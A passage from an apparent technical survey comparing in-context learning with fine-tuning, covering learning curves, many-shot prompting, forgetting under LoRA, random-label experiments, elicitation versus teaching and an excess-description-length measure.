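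*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) later extended the idea to prompts without labelled examples. Its method temporarily updates the model as it reads a long prompt, using the text itself as the training signal. This raised four models' average scores on a set of long-context tests by 2.9 to 4.1 points, and raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on questions about long real-world documents by 5.6 points. The gains suggest that models also fail to use some of the information in ordinary long texts.

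### The studies compared

The table lists what each study kept the same, what it changed and what it found.

| Study | Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues | OPT model and 16 examples | Method, model size and choice of checkpoint | Fine-tuning matched or beat ICL on HANS; in the largest model, it led only when HANS labels decided the checkpoint |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Model, training strings and type of score | Method, model and number of altered grammar rules | Fine-tuning usually led on the original grammar; the methods tied on altered ones |
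| Confavreux and colleagues | Model, examples and their order | Method and angle of the dividing line; order of labels for ICL | Similar accuracy with different biases; alternating labels made ICL fail |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash and the source data, though ICL sometimes got only an eighth of it | Method, type of inference and whether training included added inferences | ICL usually led on new uses of stated facts; added inferences closed the gap on reversals |
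| Akyürek and colleagues, BIG-Bench Hard | Llama 3.1 8B and ten examples in the prompt | Whether the weights also changed | Average accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%, with large differences between tasks |

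## From 32 examples to the full training set, and from a few parameters to all

Most comparisons of in-context learning (ICL) and fine-tuning on the same model use only a few labelled examples. With more data, a different method may perform better. The result can also depend on how many weights fine-tuning may change, so it matters whether "full" fine-tuning means using the full training set, updating all the weights, or both.

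### Learning curves that cross

A learning curve shows how a model's score changes with the number of examples it adapts on. A 32-shot score is a point near the left end of the curve, and a full-data score is the point at the right end. The curves of two methods can cross somewhere in between. Suppose that methods A and B have these scores after n examples (the numbers are invented):

$$s_A(n) = 80 - 8\sqrt{32/n}, \qquad s_B(n) = 92 - 32\sqrt{32/n}$$

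With unlimited data, A would approach 80% and B would approach 92%. Each method's shortfall halves whenever the number of examples quadruples.

| Examples | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 72% | 60% |
| 128 | 76% | 76% |
| 512 | 78% | 84% |
| 2,048 | 79% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 79.5% | 90.2% |

A leads by 12 points at 32 examples, but B leads by almost 11 at 10,000. A is the better choice for someone who can label only 50 items, and B is better for someone with thousands of labels. Finding where the ranking reverses requires tests at sizes in between.

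Real curves cross too. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) compares a general-purpose Qwen model with a language model that had extra pretraining for ICL with many examples. It also includes two standard statistical methods that start with no knowledge at all: a random forest, which builds many decision trees and combines their votes, and nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar examples. These are the scores on sylvine, a dataset of numerical records:

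| Examples | Qwen | MachineLearningLM | Random forest | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.7% | 55.7% | 59.9% | 50.7% |
| 32 | 60.1% | 74.0% | 82.6% | 57.0% |
| 128 | 66.4% | 82.8% | 88.6% | 61.1% |
| 512 | 59.9% | 84.0% | 90.7% | 70.7% |

Qwen ranked first with 8 examples, though by less than a point, and last with 512. Its score barely improved as examples were added, although the examples were plainly informative, since the random forest improved by 31 points on them.

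The SuperGLUE comparison between 32-shot GPT-3 and BERT-Large fine-tuned on the full training set uses only one point from each model's curve of score against number of examples. The same number of examples can also improve different models by very different amounts. Training BERT-Large on another 505,000 examples from two other datasets before fine-tuning it on SuperGLUE raised its score about as much as going from one example per task to eight raised GPT-3's.

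Ye and colleagues tested whether upstream training still helps when more task data is available. They fine-tuned BART-Base, with and without upstream training, on three of CrossFit's held-out tasks, using between 32 and 4,096 examples and then the full training sets. The benefit lasted up to 2,048 examples. With the full training set, it remained on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, but faded on MNLI.

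They summarise this by saying that the gap diminishes with "millions of training examples", but MNLI has only about 392,000. CommonsenseQA has about 10,000, so the two full-data results come from training sets of very different sizes. Upstream training seems to give the model a head start that matters less as it gets more examples of the task itself.

### What the gap between few-shot and full-data scores can mean

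The full-data score that researchers often use as a target for few-shot methods depends on the model as well as the data. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) lists published scores for models fine-tuned on MNLI. BERT-Large reached 86.7%, RoBERTa 90.2%, DeBERTa-Large 91.1% and T5 92.2%. The paper also cites an earlier study in which Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each scored about 67% with examples in a multiple-choice prompt. That is about 25 points below T5, and the gap could have several causes.

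A few-shot model may do badly on a task because it lacks the ability. This seems to be true of GPT-3 on WiC, the SuperGLUE task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 examples, when guessing would score 50%, and none of the prompt wordings that OpenAI tried worked. BERT-Large reached 69.6% after fine-tuning on the full training set. A better prompt might still have brought out the ability in GPT-3.

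The model may instead have the ability but not know the dataset's labelling conventions. Suppose the first sentence is "The committee postponed its vote until Thursday" and the second is "The committee voted on Thursday". One annotator might call this entailment, and another might call it neutral because the committee could have postponed the vote again. A few examples are unlikely to show how the annotators usually labelled such cases, but several hundred thousand do. A model that learns these conventions gets more answers right without understanding the sentences any better.

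A model fine-tuned on the full training set may also learn shortcuts that work only on that dataset. If annotators often wrote contradictions by adding "not" or "never", a model can score well by looking for those words. The fine-tuned model's lead would then overstate its skill at entailment, and the few-shot model could be better on sentences from other sources.

A tester can separate these explanations to some extent. Putting the annotators' instructions in the prompt should help the few-shot model if it doesn't know the conventions. Scoring both models on entailment pairs from another source, such as HANS, should reduce the fine-tuned model's lead if that lead depends on shortcuts or local conventions. A lead that remains after both tests is better evidence of a difference in ability.

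### When thousands of examples in a prompt match full-data fine-tuning

Current models can read prompts long enough to test ICL with many more examples. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, filled prompts of 90,000 tokens with labelled examples and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained LoRA adapters for the same model, first on the same examples and then on all the available training data (5,000 to 20,000 examples). The tasks were to classify questions or requests by type or topic.

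| Dataset | Labels | Examples in the prompt | ICL | LoRA, same examples | LoRA, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 3,150 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| TREC Fine | 50 | 3,000 | 88% | 83% | 89% |
| NLU | 68 | 3,450 | 89% | 82% | 87% |
| Banking77 | 77 | 2,400 | 91% | 81% | 91% |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 3,000 | 92% | 74% | 89% |
| Average | | | 91% | 83% | 90% |

ICL therefore matched full-data fine-tuning on average while using fewer labels, since the 1-point difference is too small to matter with 250 test items per dataset. When both methods used the same examples, ICL led by 8 points.

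That lead grows steadily with the number of labels, from zero with 6 labels to 18 points with 151. One likely reason is that the fine-tuned models used a classification head, an added output layer with one output for each label. Such a layer normally starts from random values, so the model has to learn from the examples what each output stands for, and on Clinic-150 it had only about 20 examples per label. With ICL, the model can read the label names, and a name like "lost card" is a strong clue to which requests belong under it. Fine-tuning the model to write the label's name might have closed part of the gap, so the result applies only to fine-tuning with a classification head.

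Long prompts also add less time to each request than they used to. When the researchers stored the processed examples, Llama-3.1-8B took about 30% longer per request with ICL than with LoRA. On the older Llama-2-7B, ICL took more than four times as long, even with a prompt only a third as long. The newer model's attention design makes long inputs faster to process. LoRA still needs less storage, at 0.01 gigabytes per task against 11.1 for the stored examples, but training the adapter takes far longer than processing the examples once.

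### When more examples hurt

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* that ICL gets worse beyond a certain number of examples. They gave four models solved mathematics problems as examples, and accuracy rose and then fell as they added more. In a second test, they put up to 1,300 examples in the prompts of two Qwen2.5 models built for very long inputs, and accuracy dropped sharply after 900.

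They also compared ICL with fine-tuning on the same kind of data. Three examples in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000, but fine-tuning kept improving with more data while ICL declined, so the curves cross, as in the invented example. Three examples probably didn't teach the models as much mathematics as 5,000 solutions would. The models could probably solve many of the problems already, so neither the three examples nor the 5,000 added much.

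Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026) report less regular curves in *AdapShot*. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B on four tasks. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. GSM8K and MathQA consist of mathematics problems.

| Examples in the prompt | QNLI | CoLA | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 16.9% | 45.6% | 1.2% |
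| 8 | 54.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| 256 | 78.0% | 48.8% | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| 512 | 76.8% | 54.2% | 58.1% | 23.2% |
| 1,024 | 66.7% | 55.0% | out of memory | out of memory |

Ou and colleagues conclude that too many examples can interfere with the model's reasoning. But the curves are hard to interpret because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. QNLI has two possible answers, so a score of 20.3% with no examples must mean that the model often gave neither in the required form. CoLA scores rose throughout, yet always answering "acceptable" would score about 69% on its standard validation set. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B can score about 83% after LoRA training on other mathematics problems, far above any score in the table. Much of the rise and fall in scores may therefore reflect how often the model wrote its answer in the right form.

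Even so, the decline on QNLI is large. With 1,024 examples, the model scored 24 points below BERT-Base, which is about 60 times smaller and reaches 90.5% after fine-tuning on the full training set.

On shuttle, another dataset of numerical records in *MachineLearningLM*, the model with extra pretraining fell from 96.3% with 256 examples to 82.2% with 512, while a random forest improved slightly, from 99.4% to 99.5%. The additional examples were therefore probably still consistent with the task, but the language model could no longer use them properly.

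### Why the many-shot results differ

One reason is that each new example adds more on some tasks than on others. Some of Banking77's 77 classes are easy to confuse, so a model needs many examples to learn to tell them apart. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* reports that accuracy on this dataset levelled off only at 50 to 70 examples per class, or roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in total. Entailment has only two or three labels, and Dikaios and colleagues found that a few representative examples generally worked as well as a larger number for the five small instruction-tuned models they tested. Additional examples improved translation only a little, presumably because the model had already learned to translate in pretraining.

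Example length matters as well, and it varies so much that the number of shots is a poor measure of how much text the model has to handle. Xiao and colleagues fitted about 3,000 examples into 90,000 tokens, or about 30 tokens each. A worked solution to a mathematics problem can easily be ten times longer. When the examples in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* included written reasoning, accuracy on graduate-level science questions peaked at four examples.

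The scoring rules also differ. Xiao and colleagues allowed the model to produce only valid labels, so it could not be marked wrong for the form of its answer. Ou and colleagues used exact match, which counts such errors. If a very long prompt makes a model more likely to ramble or continue the list of examples, that behaviour would lower only the exact-match scores.

The best examples to include can change with their number. On Banking77, choosing the examples most similar to the new query worked best with 77 examples. As the prompt grew, random examples did better, probably because the similar ones had become repetitive. Llama-3.3-70B was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter model with few examples, but its accuracy dipped at the largest number, while the smaller model caught up.

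None of these studies varied the factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which factor matters most. A useful control would keep the same 256 examples and add irrelevant text until the prompt is as long as one with 1,024 examples. If accuracy fell just as much, length would be the cause. Otherwise, the cause would more likely be the additional examples themselves or how the model combines them.

### Does changing fewer weights preserve more?

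Fine-tuning on a new task can make a model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call forgetting. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA preserves more of the original model than full fine-tuning but also learns less, as one might expect given how few parameters it trains.

Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea by training BERT-Base on four tasks in sequence. They were RTE, MRPC (deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases), CoLA and SST-2 (judging whether film reviews are positive or negative). For N tasks, average forgetting is

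$$\bar{F} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left(a_i^{\text{just after task } i} - a_i^{\text{at the end}}\right)$$

where a_i is accuracy on task i. The last task is left out of the sum because no later training follows it.

| | Full-parameter fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Average forgetting | 19.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Average accuracy at the end | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Average accuracy just after learning each task | about 79% | about 60% |

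The last row, the average accuracy before any forgetting, is calculated from the other two. It is the final accuracy plus three quarters of the average forgetting, because only three of the four tasks could lose accuracy.

That row greatly weakens the case for LoRA. Always giving the most common answer would score about 53% on RTE's validation set, 68% on MRPC's, 69% on CoLA's and 51% on SST-2's, an average of 60%. LoRA's accuracy just after training was no higher, so on average it had apparently learned almost nothing that it could later forget. Pandey used the same learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the weights) for both methods, although LoRA usually needs a higher one than full-parameter fine-tuning.

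Pandey attributes the low forgetting to the frozen weights. In a further test, forgetting was 13.2 points when BERT's last layer was trainable and 3.1 points when only the output layer was. But without accuracies for those runs, we can't tell whether the more heavily frozen models preserved more or learned less.

Average forgetting can hide a large loss on one task. When Pandey extended the sequence with QNLI and another task, LoRA's average forgetting was only 5.6 points, but accuracy on MRPC fell by about 36, so the other tasks must have improved slightly overall. The fall on MRPC may not be the loss of a skill, because a model that switched from always answering "paraphrase" to always answering "not a paraphrase" would lose almost exactly as much, dropping from 68.4% to 31.6%.

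### Learning rate and optimiser

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it uses only one learning rate per method. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on mathematics, coding and instruction-following data, using many learning rates and saving the model at several points in each run. They measured learning by the loss on the new task and forgetting by the loss on text similar to the pretraining data.

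For every LoRA model they saved, full-parameter fine-tuning had produced a model that learned at least as much and forgot less. They found the same with Llama-2-7B on mathematics. They also reproduced the earlier result, in which LoRA learns less and forgets less, by comparing the methods only at the learning rate where each scored best on the new task. At a lower learning rate, full-parameter fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less.

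An approximation helps explain why the learning rate matters so much. Pretraining ends near a low point of the pretraining loss, where the slope is close to zero. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the two losses change by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{T} H\, \Delta\theta, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{new}} \approx g^{T}\Delta\theta$$

H describes how sharply the old loss curves around the pretrained weights, and g is the slope of the new task's loss. Halving the update reduces the damage to a quarter but keeps about half of the improvement on the new task. A smaller update can therefore be a good trade whichever weights it changes, as long as it is small enough for the approximation to hold.

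The direction of the change matters too, because H is much larger in some directions than in others. The optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into changes to the weights, affects which directions training favours. Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 with each of two optimisers, AdamW and Muon, and found that fine-tuning with the same optimiser used in pretraining gave the best balance of learning and forgetting. They propose that the pretraining optimiser shapes the model so that the same kind of update does less damage later.

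Despite these results, full-parameter fine-tuning may not cause less forgetting in ordinary use. Someone who picks the learning rate only by the score on the new task will probably choose a high one and see the usual forgetting. To find the better models, they would also have to measure forgetting.

### The same number of parameters, different amounts of forgetting

If the number of trained parameters determined forgetting, methods that train the same number would cause similar amounts of it. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compared six parameter-efficient methods with roughly matched numbers of trained parameters, choosing the learning rate separately for each and training every model three times. It did not include full fine-tuning. The table shows four of the methods after training Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 coding examples. HumanEval+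 and MBPP+ are programming tests, and forgetting is the increase in the model's loss on Wikipedia text.

| | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 50.8% | 0 |
| LoRA | 37.0% | 54.8% | 0.011 |
| DoRA | 37.8% | 56.1% | 0.014 |
| OFT | 39.0% | 54.4% | 0.025 |
| PiSSA | 40.4% | 53.9% | 0.043 |

PiSSA caused four times as much forgetting as LoRA, although the two methods train the same kind of low-rank matrices and differ mainly in where training starts. LoRA starts with an update of zero, while PiSSA starts from the dominant components of the pretrained weights, the patterns that contribute most to what each matrix does, and trains those directly. Both increases in loss were small in absolute terms. If the loss is an average per token, PiSSA's increase means the model gave each token of the Wikipedia text about 4% less probability, against 1% for LoRA.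 The choice of model mattered at least as much as the method, since LoRA caused nearly seven times less forgetting when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same data.

Li and colleagues then restored the dominant components to their pretrained state and kept the rest of the changes. For all six methods, this reduced forgetting more, on average, than restoring any other group of components. After LoRA training on mathematics, it lowered accuracy by only about 1 point on Qwen but by 27 points on Llama. In some models, the changes that damage old knowledge also seem to account for much of the new skill, so undoing the damage afterwards is not a reliable fix.

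Older comparisons don't establish which methods forget least, because few had adequate controls. Li and colleagues examined 64 papers that introduce or compare these methods. Only seven clearly reported trying at least three learning rates per method and choosing among them on separate validation data, and only nine clearly reported repeated training runs for both methods.

### What a score on the new task misses

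PiSSA ranks first of the four methods in the table on HumanEval+ but did the most damage elsewhere, which a tester who looked only at HumanEval+ would miss. Most adaptation tests likewise measure only the new task. CrossFit, for example, chooses the learning rate by the score on the new task's development set, even if that choice harms the model's other abilities. Two models can therefore have the same adaptation gain even if one has kept all its earlier abilities and the other can no longer translate.

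How much forgetting matters depends on how people use the adapted model. ICL leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a LoRA adapter can be removed. A company with a separate adapter for each task can tolerate much forgetting, because it loads each adapter only for its own task. Forgetting is more serious when one set of weights has to handle many tasks, as in a general assistant, or when developers train the same model on one task after another.

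A better test would score the model on the new task and a fixed set of other tasks, both before and after adaptation. It should give a separate score for each task, since an average can hide a collapse on one of them. It should also include the score for always giving the most common answer, which shows whether the model had any skill to lose. Measuring loss on general text takes little extra compute, but it can't replace task scores, because a small rise in average loss may hide a large decline in one rarely used ability.

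## Whether adaptation brings out an ability or teaches one

Suppose two models each score 52% on RTE with no examples and 80% after training on 32. One could already judge entailment and needed the examples only to identify the task, which researchers call elicitation, while the other learned the skill from the examples, which they call teaching. Both models improve by 28 points, so the adaptation gain doesn't show which of these happened.

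A better prompt, or five examples instead of 32, might have worked just as well for the first model, and its skill probably extends to entailment pairs from other sources. The second model's skill may cover little beyond what 32 examples could show. The distinction matters for safety because someone with very little data or money may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that a model already has.

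Bringing out an ability and teaching one differ by degree, since every new skill builds on older ones. No model could learn entailment from 32 sentence pairs if it had not already learned English. It is therefore useful to ask how much of the adapted model's performance had to come from the examples.

### Examples with wrong labels

If a model learns a task from the labels in its prompt, random labels should sharply lower its score. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 examples per prompt. They kept the inputs and replaced each label with one picked at random from the permitted answers. For nearly all models, scores fell by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

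The 12 reported models are six language models, including GPT-3, each scored in two ways. Direct scoring compares the probability of each label given the input, and channel scoring compares the probability of the input given each label.

Random labels are sometimes right, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples. On multiple choice, it kept 97% of the gain it had made with correct labels.

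To find out what the examples did contribute, the researchers changed other parts of the prompt. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under direct scoring, but by almost nothing under channel scoring. When the researchers removed either the inputs or the labels, so that the prompt no longer contained pairs, the examples helped little or not at all. The examples therefore seem to have shown the models what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out. Knowledge of which answer goes with which input must have come from earlier training, because random labels don't contain it.

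Other researchers soon found larger effects. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports tests of GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets with varying shares of correct labels. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong, or about 31 points between all correct and all wrong. The effect varied between datasets, which an average can hide. The fall was as large as 0.815 points on a hate-speech dataset, while accuracy rose slightly on some others as more labels were made wrong. The effect was often small where the model could barely do the task even with correct labels and so had little accuracy to lose.

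The same study defines a ratio that helps to interpret an adaptation gain:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{zero-shot}}}$$

The ratio is the share of the adaptation gain that disappears when the labels are random. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 74% with randomly labelled ones and 80% with correctly labelled ones, the gain is 30 points and random labels remove 6 of them, so the ratio is 6/30, or 0.2. The other four fifths of the gain can't have come from the pairing of inputs with answers.

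A high ratio is harder to interpret. Suppose a model can already classify film reviews, and the prompt labels a scathing review "positive". The wrong label may lead the model to do something other than judge sentiment, which would lower its score even though it never needed the labels to learn the task. So although an unchanged score with random labels is good evidence of elicitation, a lower score is weaker evidence of teaching.

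Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, avoided this ambiguity with a task that no model could have seen before. They showed models private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked who had written each one. LLaMA-2 models did significantly better than guessing, and they improved with more examples. They could not have learned from public text which person wrote in which style, so they must have learned it from the labels. But they presumably also relied on a general sensitivity to writing style that they had acquired in pretraining.

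Kossen and colleagues also repeated the random-label test and suggest why the earlier study found so little effect:

- It measured only whether answers were right, while random labels often lower a model's confidence before they change its answers.
- It used 16 examples in most tests, and the harm grows with more.
- Only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more strongly.
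- On some tasks, the models may have been close to guessing anyway.

On RTE, random labels lowered the average log-probability of the right answer by 0.22 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and by 0.03 in the seven-billion-parameter version. If the logarithms are natural, the larger drop corresponds to about 20% less probability.

Learning from labels in the prompt had limits in all these models. When the labels contradicted what a model had learned in pretraining, its performance levelled off before the model fully followed the new rule. Examples near the end of the prompt also influenced predictions more than earlier ones did.

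### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning, and this distinction accounts for much of the disagreement. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the examples and applies what it learned about that task in pretraining, which it can do even if the labels are wrong. In task learning, it picks up a new pairing of inputs and labels. Recognition may be enough if the examples label good reviews "positive" and bad ones "negative", but if the labels are "7" and "4", the model has to learn which is which.

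In experiments with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, Pan and colleagues found that recognising a familiar task from the prompt was enough for fairly good scores, but these scores didn't improve with model size or more examples. The ability to learn a new task from the prompt emerged in larger models and improved with more examples. Random labels should therefore do little harm to a small model with a short prompt and more harm to a large model with a long one, and Kossen and colleagues found this pattern.

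In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

Bayes' rule shows how recognition can work with so few examples. Suppose that pretraining has given a model a set of tasks, and that π(t) is the probability of task t before the model reads any examples. After N examples,

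$$P(t \mid \text{examples}) \propto \pi(t)\prod_{n=1}^{N} p(x_n, y_n \mid t)$$

If the right task starts out 1,000 times less probable than a rival, and each example is twice as probable under the right task as under the rival, the two tasks are about equally probable after 10 examples. After 20, the right one is about 1,000 times more probable. Thirty-two examples are plenty to identify a task the model already knows, even a rare one.

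The formula also implies that a task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, argue that a model can still perform such a task if a plan divides it into familiar steps. They assume the plan is given and don't study how a model might find one. Errors accumulate from step to step, so one unreliable step can spoil the result. The theory is also hard to apply to a real model, because nobody has a list of the tasks represented in its pretraining. It isn't obvious, for instance, whether telling two strangers' messages apart was a new task or a familiar one with new details.

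### Copying an example or combining information

A model can also answer correctly in context by copying the label of the most similar example, without working out the rule. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that random labels sharply lowered scores on almost all datasets when the examples resembled the test item, and copying may be the reason. On most tests, copying and applying the rule give the same answer, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

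Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task on which they lead to different answers. Each prompt invents a small language in which endings mark size and number. It gives the ending for each property separately and shows three of the four combinations:

| Meaning | Word | Form |
|---|---|---|
| small, one | gib | gib-il-um |
| small, many | vok | vok-il-nak |
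| big, one | zud | zud-or-um |
| big, many | wug | ? |

The right answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the endings of the closest example, "zud-or-um", will answer "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model can't have memorised them.

The researchers tested 17 models and compared the probabilities each assigned to these two answers. Six models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. The table shows four of the 17 models.

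| Model | Copied answer's share | Right answer ranked first of four | Right answer written without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 80% | 7% | 3% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 58% | 11% | 1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9% | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 100% | 93% |

Model size doesn't explain the split, since Pythia 12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B did not. All 17 models have 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the test covers only one kind of combination.

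Yang and colleagues then tested whether copying was masking an ability to combine. In a 360-million-parameter model, they penalised the attention components that favoured the copied answer until those components almost ignored the closest example. The model still never produced the right form, so copying had not been masking a fully developed ability, or at least not one that this intervention could reveal.

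The researchers also tested whether practice could produce the skill. They continued pretraining a 1.7-billion-parameter model on ordinary text mixed with 3% synthetic documents, which contained definitions of endings followed by questions about them. After 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of them synthetic, the model wrote the right form 56% of the time, up from almost never, and by the end of training it nearly always did. LoRA training on such documents also brought five larger models to nearly perfect scores, but it didn't reliably improve their results on other tests of combining rules. This evidence suggests that the training taught the models a skill, but a narrow one.

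A model can gain an ability gradually, as OLMo-2-7B did during pretraining. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the property named in the question began to influence the answer more than the closest example did. By then the model could already handle the separate parts of the task, but it ranked the right combination first more often than chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens. It wrote the combination without being given options in at least 15% of cases only after about 3.6 trillion.

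### Small updates with large effects

The size of a fine-tuning update can help show whether it taught the model an ability or brought out one it had. A few parameters can't store much new knowledge, so if changing only a few greatly improves a model, the model probably already had most of what it needed.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 study, trained only a small, randomly chosen set of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. By comparison, LoRA can train tens of thousands of parameters for a single large matrix, even at a low rank.

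At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That is far too little to store a body of knowledge, but enough to redirect what the network already computes. However, some of the gap may come from the pretrained model answering in the wrong form, which a small change could correct without affecting the ability of interest. "Up to half" also describes the best cases, not the typical one. The result also does not show how much data someone would need.

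*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports the results of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct models on as few as 29 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse.

The large model had more parameters in which to store what it learned, but this doesn't explain the difference between it and the smaller models. It still improved substantially when the researchers trained it with a rank-1 LoRA, which has 0.03% as many trainable parameters. If that percentage is of all 32 billion parameters, the LoRA has roughly 10 million, far fewer than even the smallest model.

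They conclude that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models. This is plausible, but larger models might also learn faster, and these results don't distinguish between the two explanations. The 29 solutions also aren't comparable to 29 labels, because a solution may run to thousands of tokens and the model learns from predicting each one.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, examined the internals of models whose abilities they knew in advance. Some were small networks with a program written directly into them, and others had learned artificial grammars. Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying ability. It usually added a "wrapper", a small transformation of the ability's output, often confined to a few weights or neurons. Pruning those weights or neurons restored the model's earlier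 behaviour.

One of their tasks shows how a wrapper can produce a misleading score. The researchers take a network that can count one letter in a string and fine-tune it to count another. In the training strings, the second letter always occurs a fixed number of times more than the first, so the network can get every training example right by counting the old letter and adding a constant. If it does this, it will also score perfectly on test strings with the same pattern, without having learned to count the second letter.

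The researchers also found that abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed came back after a few steps of further training. A model may therefore show no sign of an ability and still be very close to having it. They found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple stories, but large models may behave differently, especially after long fine-tuning.

### Counting the bits a model absorbs

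Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model takes from its training examples. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Before training on the first example, record the model's loss on its label in bits. This is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave the right label, so a model guessing between two answers has a loss of 1 bit.
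2. Train the model on that example.
3. Do the same with each remaining example in turn, always recording the loss before training on it.
4. Add up the losses.
5. Finish training, with more passes over the data if needed, and measure the average loss on new test examples. Multiply it by the number of training examples and subtract the result from the sum.

The result is the excess description length, or EDL:

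$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights after i − 1 examples, θ* for the final weights, ℓ for the loss on one label and L_test for the average loss on test examples.

The name comes from data compression. Suppose Alice has the labelled examples, and Bob has the same inputs, the same starting model and the same training procedure. Alice can send Bob the labels one at a time, using a code based on the model's current predictions, and both train their copies of the model on each label before she sends the next. The sum of the losses is the number of bits she needs. The amount subtracted is the number of bits she would need to send the same labels using the finished model. The difference is the part of the message that went into making the model better at predicting new examples.

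Take two models that each train on 32 yes-or-no labels. Both begin with a loss of 1 bit and end with a test loss of 0.2 bits, so they make the same improvement. The first stays at 1 bit for four examples and then drops to 0.2 for the other 28:

$$4 \times 1 + 28 \times 0.2 - 32 \times 0.2 = 9.6 - 6.4 = 3.2 \text{ bits}$$

The second improves steadily over all 32 examples, with an average loss of 0.6 bits:

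$$32 \times 0.6 - 32 \times 0.2 = 19.2 - 6.4 = 12.8 \text{ bits}$$

The second model took in four times as much information as the first to reach the same point. The first behaves as if adaptation only had to select which of its existing abilities to use.

The contrast is clearer across different numbers of training examples. The table gives the EDL per example if each model trains on the data once.

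| Training examples | Sudden drop after four | Steady improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.40 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 16 | 0.20 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 32 | 0.10 bits | 0.40 bits |

Donoway and colleagues distinguish elicitation from teaching mainly by how the EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. In elicitation it falls, because later examples add nothing, while in teaching it may rise at first. Their example of a rise is a task made up of K separate facts, each of which the model has to see at least once. While most facts are still missing from the training data, adding examples makes each one more useful for the test as a whole. The EDL per example peaks when the number of examples is about 1.8 times K, then declines as repeats become common.

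The sign depends on the smallest number of training examples the tester uses. With only two examples, the first model in the table would have an EDL of zero, so its curve also rises before it falls. The curve will rise at first for any model that needs more than one example to start improving. The number of examples at which the curve peaks is therefore more informative than whether it peaks.

### What the measure assumes

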